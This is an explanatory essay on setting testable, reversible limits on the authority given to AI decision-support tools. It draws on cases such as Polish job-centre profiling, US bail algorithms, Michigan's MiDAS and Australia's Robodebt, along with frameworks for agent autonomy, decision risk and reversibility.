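# How much authority to give AI decision-support systems: setting limits that can be tested and reversed

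## What is delegated when an AI tool supports a decision

A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or drafts a decision that a person or an organisation is responsible for. Job centres have used such systems to group unemployed people, police forces use them to rate the danger to victims of violence, and ministries use them to summarise asylum interviews. A member of staff still signs the decision, but the signature doesn't show how much that person influenced it. A Polish scheme of the last decade is a useful example.

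Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with different rights to training, subsidised work and other help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, pieced together how it worked, largely from ministry documents. The tool used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from data the job centre already held, such as age, gender and education, and a case-worker chose the other sixteen from fixed lists while interviewing the person. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and summed the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it. It then multiplied the sums by coefficients, compared the result with fixed cut-offs and recommended a group. People in the second group could apply for a wide range of help, while those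 in the third lost the right to any regular programme.

Case-workers could change the recommendation, and had to give a reason only if they did. They changed fewer than 4% of profiles. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that tracks automated decisions, gives an early figure of just under 1%. It offers two explanations: case-workers lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

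A low override rate would not be a problem if the tool were nearly always right. Some case-workers also influenced the outcome earlier, through the answers they typed in, which the override rate does not capture. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from a Berlin research institute, reports that some clerks treated the computer's result as final, while others treated it as one part of a wider assessment. The tool also used simple scoring rules, not machine learning. Even so, the decision matched the recommendation for more than nine people in ten.

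Delegated authority is the set of decisions that a tool may settle or act on without fresh human approval, together with the limits attached. The Polish tool had no such authority on paper but a great deal in practice, and nobody had set the limits. Any organisation that brings in such a tool faces the question of how much speed and volume to allow, and within what limits, which the Polish ministry never asked itself in this form. Staff shortages make the question pressing. In FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, argues that government no longer has the people to check everything its AI tools do. He would still restrict the tools to minimal privileges, with a sound risk-management framework and continuous monitoring.

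### Gathering, analysing, choosing, acting

The labels "automated" and "not automated" are too coarse for the Polish scheme. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a system may perform: gathering information, analysing it, choosing among options, and carrying out the choice. Each function can be fully manual, fully automatic, or anywhere in between. The paper offers the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

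A system can be automated to a different degree in each of the four functions because they are separate pieces of work. The Polish tool gathered about a third of its information automatically and got the rest from a case-worker. Its analysis was fully automatic, and the case-worker never saw the formula. The choice was partly automated, since the tool proposed a single group that the case-worker had to confirm with a click. The tool did not carry out any action, although the group, once accepted, determined what help the person could ask for.

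Judging a tool by the choosing step alone can understate its influence, as a British case shows. Since April 2026, the Home Office, the interior ministry that decides asylum claims, has had software that turns the transcript of an asylum interview into a summary. The software offers no verdict, so it rates zero on choosing and acting. But according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, the summary is what the decision maker reads, so a fact left out at the analysis step may never reach the person who chooses. The ministry checked 203 summaries and 45 failed, a rate of 22%. It has not published the marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 45 would have changed an outcome.

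### The right to decide and the power to decide

The person who signs a decision may not be the one who makes it, even when no AI is involved. Top executives, for example, may rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A plainer name for real authority is "effective authority".

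Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must pick one project out of several, or none. At the start the projects all look alike, and at least one of them would do serious damage. The subordinate studies them and learns what each is worth with probability *e*. The superior can study them too, and learns the same with probability *E*. Studying costs both of them effort, and the cost climbs steeply as they approach certainty. If the superior has done her homework, she picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. If she has not, and the subordinate has, she takes his proposal. That is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his favourite serves her interests. If neither of them knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore:

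*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − the cost of her own study

The middle term, (1 − *E*)·*e*, is the share of cases in which the superior rubber-stamps the subordinate's choice. She may overrule any proposal, but approving is her best move when she is uninformed, because she would have to pick an alternative at random and could end up with the damaging project.

A tool in the subordinate's place always has a recommendation ready, so *e* is close to 1 and the tool's share of effective authority is roughly 1 − *E*. A reviewer who has time to inform herself properly on one case in ten keeps effective authority over about a tenth of the cases, though she has formal authority over all of them. A person who approves every recommendation can therefore hold the right to decide while the tool in effect makes the decisions. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control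 to subordinates. Organisations tend to create both, because they buy decision-support tools to get through more cases faster. Telling reviewers to be more careful will therefore do little unless they also get the time and evidence that would raise *E*.

The analogy has limits. Much of the paper concerns initiative. A subordinate works harder at finding good projects when he expects his proposals to stand, and this is a main reason for giving him formal authority. Software needs no such encouragement, so that argument for delegation does not apply to it. The *α* term still applies, because although a tool has no career to advance, the people who built it had aims of their own. The Polish ministry adjusted its formula until the three groups contained about 20%, 60% and 20% of the unemployed, and later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that it did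 no statistical work on what people needed or on their chances of finding a job. A case-worker who clicked "accept" was deferring to a plan for dividing a budget. "Passing authority to the machine" is therefore shorthand. In Poland the authority went to the officials who approved the weights and cut-offs, and neither parliament nor the public knew about the target.

Laws differ in the kind of authority they consider. Spanish police use a risk score called VioGén, also a statistical formula, to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner. Officers may raise the score by hand, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains, and they are trained to overrule it when the evidence calls for that. They nonetheless accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials interviewed for The Star's *An algorithm told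 police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). That figure may be out of date, since the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Spanish law requires audits and other controls for automated public decisions only where no human takes part. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, argues that a score officers leave unchanged 95% of the time should be independently audited too.

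A similar dispute is under way in the United States. In an opinion piece, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) criticises the Department of Homeland Security for keeping AI tools out of the high-risk category on the ground that a human reviews their output. Colorado has taken the opposite approach to hiring. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes the rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November 2026: the state presumes that an AI score influenced a decision if the employer reviewed the score before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence on questions close to those about *E*: what else the reviewer looked at, how long she had, and whether she had the authority to disagree.

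### Five roles for the user

Newer systems, called AI agents, do more than recommend. They plan a task, use other software and take steps on their own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts them by what is left for the user to do.

| Role of the user | Who does the work | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user, with help from the agent on request | Everything; the user plans and steers |
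| Collaborator | Both, from a shared plan | Edit the plan, or take over any task |
| Consultant | Mostly the agent | Give preferences and feedback, and ask for changes |
| Approver | The agent | Supply passwords, clear obstacles, sign off consequential steps |
| Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Their main claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy, the extent to which it is designed to run without its user, separately from its capability, which is what it is able to do. To illustrate this, they describe one agent at all five levels, with the same tools and the same request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI). A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can have high autonomy if it only runs sums in the background. They also note that a disengaged user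 in the approver role may approve actions without checking them, a problem that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

The separation is sound advice for designers, but the measurement Feng and colleagues suggest doesn't clearly maintain it. They suggest running an agent alone, then adding human help round by round until it reaches a pass mark. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed, which looks a lot like a test of capability. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), uses two scales. An agent's capability level sets the highest level it can be allowed. Reviewers then choose an allowed level at or below that limit, based on the possible harm, how far staff can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the system goes back for redesign.

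Neither scale would have revealed the problem in Poland. Zheng and colleagues put decision support on the second of their five allowed levels because the tool only advises and people carry everything out, though they note that bad advice can make human decisions worse. The profiling tool belongs on that level, yet staff let it decide more than 96% of cases. It is hard to place on the scale of Feng and colleagues. The case-worker looks like an operator, since nothing happened until she filled in the questionnaire, but also like an approver, since at the end she could only accept or refuse. Levels of this kind record how designers or managers intend to divide the work, so they are a good way to write down formal authority, but finding out who holds effective authority requires measurement.

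People often describe these arrangements in looser terms. A human is *in the loop* when nothing takes effect until a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the tool acts and a person watches, ready to step in. A human is *out of the loop* when the tool acts and nobody can step in. Prior review means checking a decision before it takes effect, and later review means checking it afterwards. An organisation can have later review even with the human out of the loop, but that review protects people only where staff can still undo the decision in time.

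### An invented claims office

In a hypothetical example, an office decides 2,000 benefit claims a day. A tool reads each claim and recommends paying it, holding it for more information, or refusing it. Normally 1% of the recommendations, or 20 a day, are wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Eight reviewers each have six hours a day for checking.

That comes to 48 hours, or about 86 seconds per claim if the reviewers look at every one. For a straightforward renewal, that may be enough to form an independent view. For a claim with a disputed medical history, it is barely enough to open the file, which leaves the reviewer in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, whose best move is to approve. The reviewers' catch rate is the share of the 20 wrong recommendations that they correct. It could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the office cannot work it out from the number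 of approvals or the hours on the timesheet.

The office could adopt either of two blanket policies. Under full trust, every recommendation takes effect as soon as the tool produces it, with no human check. Under full restriction, the office either bars the tool or requires a person to work through each claim herself before any recommendation takes effect.

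## Full trust and full restriction as policies

Software can decide a case in seconds, and it applies the same rule to every case. People get tired, and their opinions and interests influence their decisions, as *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges, although the guide is mostly about the dangers of automation. Even the Royal Commission that condemned Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, accepted that automation can make public services faster, cheaper and more consistent when governments do it well, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

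An office could keep much of that advantage and still let staff correct the tool when it errs. The stronger argument for full trust is that these corrections often make decisions worse. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from American bail courts.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction, and an article by the Minneapolis Fed explains that an algorithm trained on thousands or millions of past cases can predict better than a person. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges add anything to such a prediction. In the large mid-Atlantic city they studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. A tool scored each risk from 1 to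 6, using facts such as age and earlier convictions, and recommended release, release with regular check-ins, or detention. Judges often overruled it, sometimes to release defendants and sometimes to detain them.

Comparing the judges' raw misconduct rates would be unfair, because a lenient judge releases riskier people. The study therefore compares each judge with the tool at her own release rate:

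Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool)

If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, *M*(judge) is the share of those released who go on to commit misconduct. *M*(tool) is the share who would have committed misconduct if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means her ranking was worse than the tool's.

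*M*(tool) is hard to measure because it includes people whom the judge jailed, who had no chance to miss a hearing. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by tossing a coin. The remaining tenth, who beat the tool, overruled it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of facts that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic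 factors such as race. The weaker judges also overweighted out-of-state addresses, and they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another judge's defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so its description of the best tenth rests on about six people. The finding about the majority is more reliable, and other research has found similar patterns. Angelova and colleagues cite work on hiring, where managers who often overruled a test ended up with worse recruits, and on an irregular heartbeat, where most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrule release recommendations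 to detain defendants, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. It also argues that case-by-case review is the wrong safeguard altogether.

In child welfare, however, some studies suggest that caseworkers made decisions more accurate and narrowed racial gaps by overruling a screening tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) also found that a judge's bail decisions were better than a tool's recommendations, unless one considers misconduct by a released defendant much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. The paper used preliminary data from the first randomised trial of the tool, a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. For the vast majority of defendants, the best choice was release on a signature, without cash bail, which suggests that the tool's advice was too severe.

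The two bail studies are compatible because they test different things. Holding the release rate fixed shows who ranks defendants better, while the trial also tested the cut-off between lenient and harsh treatment. A tool can rank people well but have a cut-off that sends too many of them to jail. The right cut-off depends on how bad one thinks a week in jail is compared with a missed hearing. A court that fully trusted the tool would accept the designers' judgment on that question as well as the tool's predictions.

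The mid-Atlantic tool also deserved some trust because the city had built it for its own defendants, tested it on them and updated it several times. Michigan and Australia gave automated systems a great deal of authority without doing similar work.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In late 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). A state report described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The agency would approve a claim, pay it, then reverse the approval and accuse the claimant of fraud. According to a submission published by the Maryland General Assembly, the penalty was 400% of the amount in question, so someone accused of wrongly drawing $2,000 faced a further $8,000, and the state could take the money directly from the person's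 wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015. Two years later it finished re-examining the cases that had not gone to appeal and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017).

| How the agency had first decided | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
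| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review that cleared people in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). Another figure, 92%, comes from appeals, in which only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). People who appeal are more likely to have a good case, so appeals overstate the error rate. The 85% figure is the best of the three because it covers every finding that the computer made alone and that nobody appealed.

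Some of the errors came from bad data. Records described by Government Technology point to a major fault in importing information, which meant the agency often accused people without all the facts it needed. The records also suggest that officials should have known of the fault more than a year before they stopped. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later learned that the person had not earned them in the weeks of the claim.

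In most of the reversed cases, though, the claimants really had received money they were not owed but had not meant to deceive anyone. The software may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments. But fraud requires intent, which a comparison of wage and benefit records can't establish, and the agency let the same program decide both whether people had been overpaid and whether they had committed fraud. A competent test on a few hundred cases would probably have exposed the problem before the state began to take people's wages. The state is refunding more than $20.8 million.

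### Robodebt

Australia repeated the mistake with wages on a much larger scale. Its law bases a person's benefit on what she earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services divided the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office evenly across the fortnights they covered, and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time. If the averaged figure was high enough to reduce her benefit and she could not explain the difference, the department told her she owed money.

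A hypothetical worker earns A$26,000 in a year, all from 13 fortnights of full-time work at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 she has no job, truthfully reports no income and draws benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings across all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she wrongly appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work.

She could disprove the debt with payslips, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months (Royal Commission overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of recipients would make contact, so the designers could expect most debts to be based on averaging alone. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through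 the online system had such a debt.

Before the scheme, compliance officers checked about 20,000 files a year, picking those most likely to show an overpayment and asking employers for exact figures. After September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

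Officials carried on with Robodebt despite repeated warnings, so the record poorly fits the common account of misplaced faith in a computer. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. Tribunal members later rejected debts based on it, and officials corrected those cases but continued with the rest. By the start of 2017 newspapers were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts, yet roughly four-fifths of the reviews came later, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious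 corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while it prepared the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government.

Automation increased the scheme's scale and removed the officers who used to check. The budget package containing the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, The New Daily (2026) reported after a court approved a further settlement in June 2026. That settlement includes A$475 million in compensation.

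### How far the two cases apply to machine learning

Robodebt used arithmetic and rules that people had written. MiDAS is also usually classed as a rule-based system, although the state describes it only as a computer program working from available information. Neither used machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past cases. The 85% error rate in Michigan therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate of a language model or a modern risk score, and anyone who quotes it as a warning about "AI" in general is claiming too much.

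Learned systems are harder to control in one respect. Anyone who knew how casual workers earn their money could have seen the flaw in income averaging before the first letter went out. But a machine-learned rule may be unreadable even to the managers and auditors responsible for it, as Caetano and colleagues point out. The organisation can then find the rule's faults only by testing.

Learned systems carry the same danger of repeated error. A fault in a shared program recurs in every case that meets its conditions, unlike a careless officer's scattered mistakes in her own files. In both Australia and the United States, the claimants were best placed to notice the errors but had the least power to stop the process. In Michigan, the agency's notices were also inadequate, so people missed the deadline to appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended remedies that would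 suit a learned system equally well: a clear path to review, publication of rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with power to audit automated decisions.

Accuracy testing could not have prevented the unlawful debts either. Even software that averaged incomes without error would have produced them, because the instruction to average incomes broke the law.

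### The case for keeping the tool out

Some reasons to restrict a tool, such as confidentiality, have nothing to do with how often it is right. An employee who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot has disclosed it whether or not the answer is any good.

In 2023 Samsung barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks restricted ChatGPT the same year. But Samsung announced its own model, Gauss, that November, and in 2024 JPMorgan began giving tens of thousands of employees LLM Suite, an in-house assistant built on outside companies' models. The companies had mainly worried about where their data went, and tools under their own control addressed much of that concern. A ban was a reasonable way to protect data until such tools were ready, though it worked only as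 far as staff obeyed it.

Legal duty is a more lasting reason. People often have a right to impartial review of what the government does to them, and a reviewer can't examine reasoning that nobody understands. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes this argument and adds that many people regard a human decision as morally better and more legitimate. It also gives a practical reason to keep the power to overrule, because a file may contain an error or a case may be too unusual for the general rule to fit. A lower error rate does not answer the legal argument, because someone who loses her income may be entitled to reasons even if the decision was correct.

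Some tools have never been tested for the job in question. Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether they should use AI for a task at all before asking how, and they supply questionnaires to help. Their 2022 description of AI as an immature technology is dated, but they also observe that an organisation has reasons to underestimate risk when the assessment leaves room for discretion, and this still holds. Robodebt's officials launched the full online system without properly evaluating their own pilot. A rule against using untested tools to make decisions would have stopped them, at least until somebody had compared averaged incomes with real payslips.

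### Acts that no test record would justify delegating

A test record consists of many past decisions whose right answers are now known. No such record exists for nuclear launches, and nobody would want to create one. Simulations can show how a system behaves in the crises its designers thought of, but even a very low measured error rate would leave doubt about how it would behave in a real crisis. A single mistaken launch could kill millions of people, which no later correction could undo.

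The United States and China came to a similar conclusion in 2024, when they jointly stated that AI systems should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. The usual example in favour of a human decision is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computerised warning of an American missile launch to be false and chose not to alert his superiors. One good judgement is little evidence of what other officers would have done, but the case for the ban rests on the lack of any evidence that could show a machine to be reliable enough, not on people being reliable.

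Prohibitions of this kind are narrower than they sound. Keating describes a CNN report from September 2026 about American plans to board a Chinese ship believed to be carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war. A ban on AI launching weapons would not have applied, because people made every decision. The 2024 statement covers choosing and acting, the last two of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish, but not the information on which a president would base a choice.

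### What restriction costs

Barring a tool leaves the decisions with people, who also make errors. Michigan's agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that its investigators helped make. The cases referred to them may have been harder than the rest, so the gap between 44% and 85% doesn't cleanly measure what the investigators contributed. Still, an error rate near one half reflects poorly on human judgement, at least when a computer has opened the case with an accusation. In a separate run of appeals up to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions.

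Restriction may also protect less careful individual attention than people imagine. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes 2001 research which found that a simple decision tree with a handful of cues could accurately reproduce bail decisions in the UK. A court that refuses an algorithm may therefore still be relying on a simple rule that nobody has written down or tested.

Under the softer form of full restriction, staff may consult the tool but must work through every case themselves. This may not improve their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that people who decide with the help of software often do no better than people who decide alone. The paper describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite other evidence that should have prompted doubt. It also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore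 a tool after seeing it make a mistake, sometimes even when the evidence plainly shows that it is more accurate than a person. An organisation can show algorithm aversion as easily as an individual can, if it bans a tool after one embarrassing error without asking how often its staff make the same one.

### The numbers that neither policy produces

To compare the two policies, suppose that the invented claims office's 2,000 daily claims consist of 1,600 routine renewals and 400 claims with a disputed medical history, and that the tool's 20 daily errors fall mostly among the disputed claims. Suppose also that a reviewer with about seven minutes per claim sometimes makes mistakes on dull renewals but handles disputes better than the tool does.

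| Claims per day | Wrong if the tool decides | Wrong if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 renewals | 4 | 16 |
| 400 disputed claims | 16 | 8 |
| All 2,000 | 20 | 24 |

Full trust results in 20 wrong decisions a day and full restriction results in 24. Full restriction also requires 40 reviewers, because 2,000 claims a day at a little over seven minutes each take 240 hours, and each reviewer has six hours a day for reviewing. If the tool decides the renewals and people decide the disputed claims, there are 12 wrong decisions a day, and the existing eight reviewers have just enough time.

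The gain depends entirely on knowing which claims the tool handles well. An office that guessed wrong, giving the disputed claims to the tool and the renewals to its staff, would make 32 errors a day, more than under either blanket policy. Based on the bail study, a court could also set different limits for different judges, letting the few who beat the tool overrule it freely and asking more of the others before they do so. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will be right everywhere, because the right policy depends on the skill of the people involved.

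Under full trust, the office would not learn the figures in the table, because nobody checks the decisions and the office finds errors only through complaints. A ban would leave it with no recommendations to check. The easiest way to start is with a restricted arrangement in which staff decide each claim without seeing the tool's recommendation, which the office stores. Someone later establishes the right answer in a sample of claims, including some on which the person and the tool agreed.

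## Sorting decisions by harm, ambiguity and reversibility

An office needs a list of the decisions its tool takes part in, not just a list of tools, before it can find out which claims the tool handles well. The invented claims office has one tool, but it can recommend paying, holding or refusing, on either a routine renewal or a disputed claim, which makes six decisions. If the office authorised "the claims tool" as a whole, all six would get the same limits, even though a wrong payment costs the office money and a wrong refusal may lead to a claimant losing her home.

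*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, also advises managers to focus on the decision AI affects rather than on the use of AI. It sorts decisions by ambiguity, which is how unclear the data leave the answer, and by risk, which is how much damage a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. The examples come from One New Zealand, a telecoms company that had more than fifty AI agents in use in early 2026.

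| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Picking the audience for a marketing campaign | Automate, with a person watching for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | Automate within strict limits; people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Drafting campaign ideas | Let staff experiment and choose |
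| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity on the network | A person decides; AI supplies analysis |

For the consequential decisions, the company's leaders began with a rule that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and used that rule to decide which customer requests an agent could handle alone. A decision can also change type, so an office has to sort again whenever a tool's job grows. One New Zealand's marketing staff started by asking agents for content and are now building campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR regards as a move from exploratory to strategic.

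The matrix is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The executives described how they divide the work, but nobody compared their results with those of companies that divide it differently. The company One New Zealand also approved the material about itself. The matrix is a useful way to start a list, but the interviews can't show that sorting decisions this way reduces errors.

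It also puts severity and reversibility on one scale, although a serious mistake can be reversible and a minor one permanent. A bank that freezes the wrong company's account may be able to lift the freeze within the hour, while a shop can't unsend a tactless birthday message. Severity and reversibility need separate columns because later review is no use for a decision that staff can't undo in time. Such a decision needs review before it takes effect, or the office must keep it away from the tool.

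In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose matching oversight to risk, with a person on the loop where the risk is low and in the loop where it is medium or high. They concede that human review causes delay, which may be dangerous in a medical emergency. A single risk score can't settle such a case, because high stakes are a reason both to check the decision and to act quickly.

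Ambiguity also needs its own column. An office can measure it easily by giving the same hundred claims to two experienced officers, separately, and counting how often they disagree. If they agree on nearly all of the claims, the office can count the tool's errors against their answers. If they disagree on a third, many of the tool's apparent errors will be differences of opinion, and no test will produce a very meaningful error rate.

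### A test of reversibility

A decision is reversible if

detection time + correction time < correction window

and the cost of undoing it is bearable. Detection time is how long it takes to notice the error. The correction window is the time within which undoing the decision still prevents most of its harm.

Suppose the claims office wrongly refuses a woman's claim and her rent is due in 14 days. The office learns of wrong refusals through appeals after 30 days and needs another two days to pay, so she would get her money on day 32, more than two weeks after her rent is due. The office can correct its record and send her the arrears, but by then she may have borrowed at a very high interest rate or received notice to leave, and the correction would not reverse those harms.

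The office could shorten the detection time by having a second person recheck every refusal within three days. The total would then fall to five days, and most wrong refusals would pass the test. The office could also widen the window by continuing to pay claimants at the old rate while they appeal, but this would cost money when the refusal was right.

An average detection time can hide the errors that matter most, because it leaves out those that are never detected. When someone who was wrongly refused doesn't appeal, the office can find the error only by checking a sample of its refusals itself. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a measure called rollback success that would expose the problem. It is the share of supposedly reversible actions that an organisation can undo within a time it has declared in advance.

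Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that a manager's approval does not make a risky action safer to take back. They separate an agent's autonomy from its agency, meaning what it can perceive and affect. At the first of their five levels of agency, the system only reasons about material someone has given it. The second level adds safe local tools, and the third adds read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth, the system can write things that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. At the fifth, it can make payments, final submissions and other changes that are hard to undo. Reversibility belongs on this scale because it depends on the action and how hard it is to roll back in practice, while who must authorise the action is a question about autonomy.

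Having a supervisor sign each refusal may make an error less likely, but if she misses one, the rent is still due in 14 days. Safin and Balta instead recommend write staging, in which the agent writes to a provisional record that takes effect only when someone commits it. If the draft is wrong, staff can discard it without changing the official record.

However, staging a refusal as a draft protects the record more than it protects the claimant. Unless the office pays her in the meantime, she has no more money than if the refusal were final.

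One of Safin and Balta's examples also suggests that reversibility doesn't depend on the action alone. A public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. An email can't be recalled once someone has read it, but Safin and Balta class sending it as reversible, partly because the recipient will notice a misdirected document and pass it on. That reason depends on who receives the email and how quickly they notice the mistake, so it wouldn't apply if nobody checked the mailbox.

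They also regard a read-only agent as fairly safe at high autonomy, since it can't alter official records. The Home Office's asylum summariser doesn't alter records either, but it can affect who may stay in the country. An office should therefore classify such a tool by the decision people make with its output.

For the invented claims office, the list might look like this, with times in days.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Ambiguity | Time to find and fix | Window | Reversible? |
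|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a renewal | Overpayment | Low | 35 | 90 | Yes |
| Refuse a renewal | Unpaid rent | Low | 32 | 14 | No |
| Pay a disputed claim | Overpayment | High | 120 | 90 | No |
| Refuse a disputed claim | Unpaid rent | High | 32 | 14 | No |
| Hold either kind | Unpaid rent, if the hold lasts | Varies | Until a person picks it up | 14 | Only if someone is quick |

The office has longer to correct a wrong payment, but not unlimited time. After three months the claimant has spent the money, and recovering it may hurt her as much as a refusal would have. Robodebt's debts, some of them years old, were an extreme case. Disputed payments take longest to correct here because the office needs fresh medical evidence. Paying a renewal is the only decision that is both clear-cut and reversible, so it is the obvious one to give the tool first.

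### The value of being able to stop

The office can apply the same thinking to adopting the tool, since that decision may also turn out wrong. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible choices deserve a stricter standard. Someone who builds on wild land may learn too late that it was worth more untouched. A project that breaks even on average is therefore a bad one if it can't be undone and better information is coming, because going ahead gives up the chance to act on that information.

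Suppose an office is considering using a tool for two periods. There is a 0.6 probability that the tool is good, in which case full use gains 100 per period, and a 0.4 probability that it is bad, in which case full use loses 150 per period. The expected gain from full use in one period is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0. If the office uses the tool at all in the first period, it learns by the end of that period whether the tool is good.

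| Policy | Total if the tool is good | Total if it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irrevocably for both periods | +200 | −300 | 0 |
| Use it on 10% of cases, then expand or stop | +110 | −15 | 60 |
| Use it on every case, then continue or stop | +200 | −150 | 60 |

The trial gains 10 or loses 15 in the first period. In the second period, the office gains 100 if the tool is good and nothing if it is bad, because it has already dropped a bad tool. The whole improvement from 0 to 60 comes from being able to stop using a bad tool.

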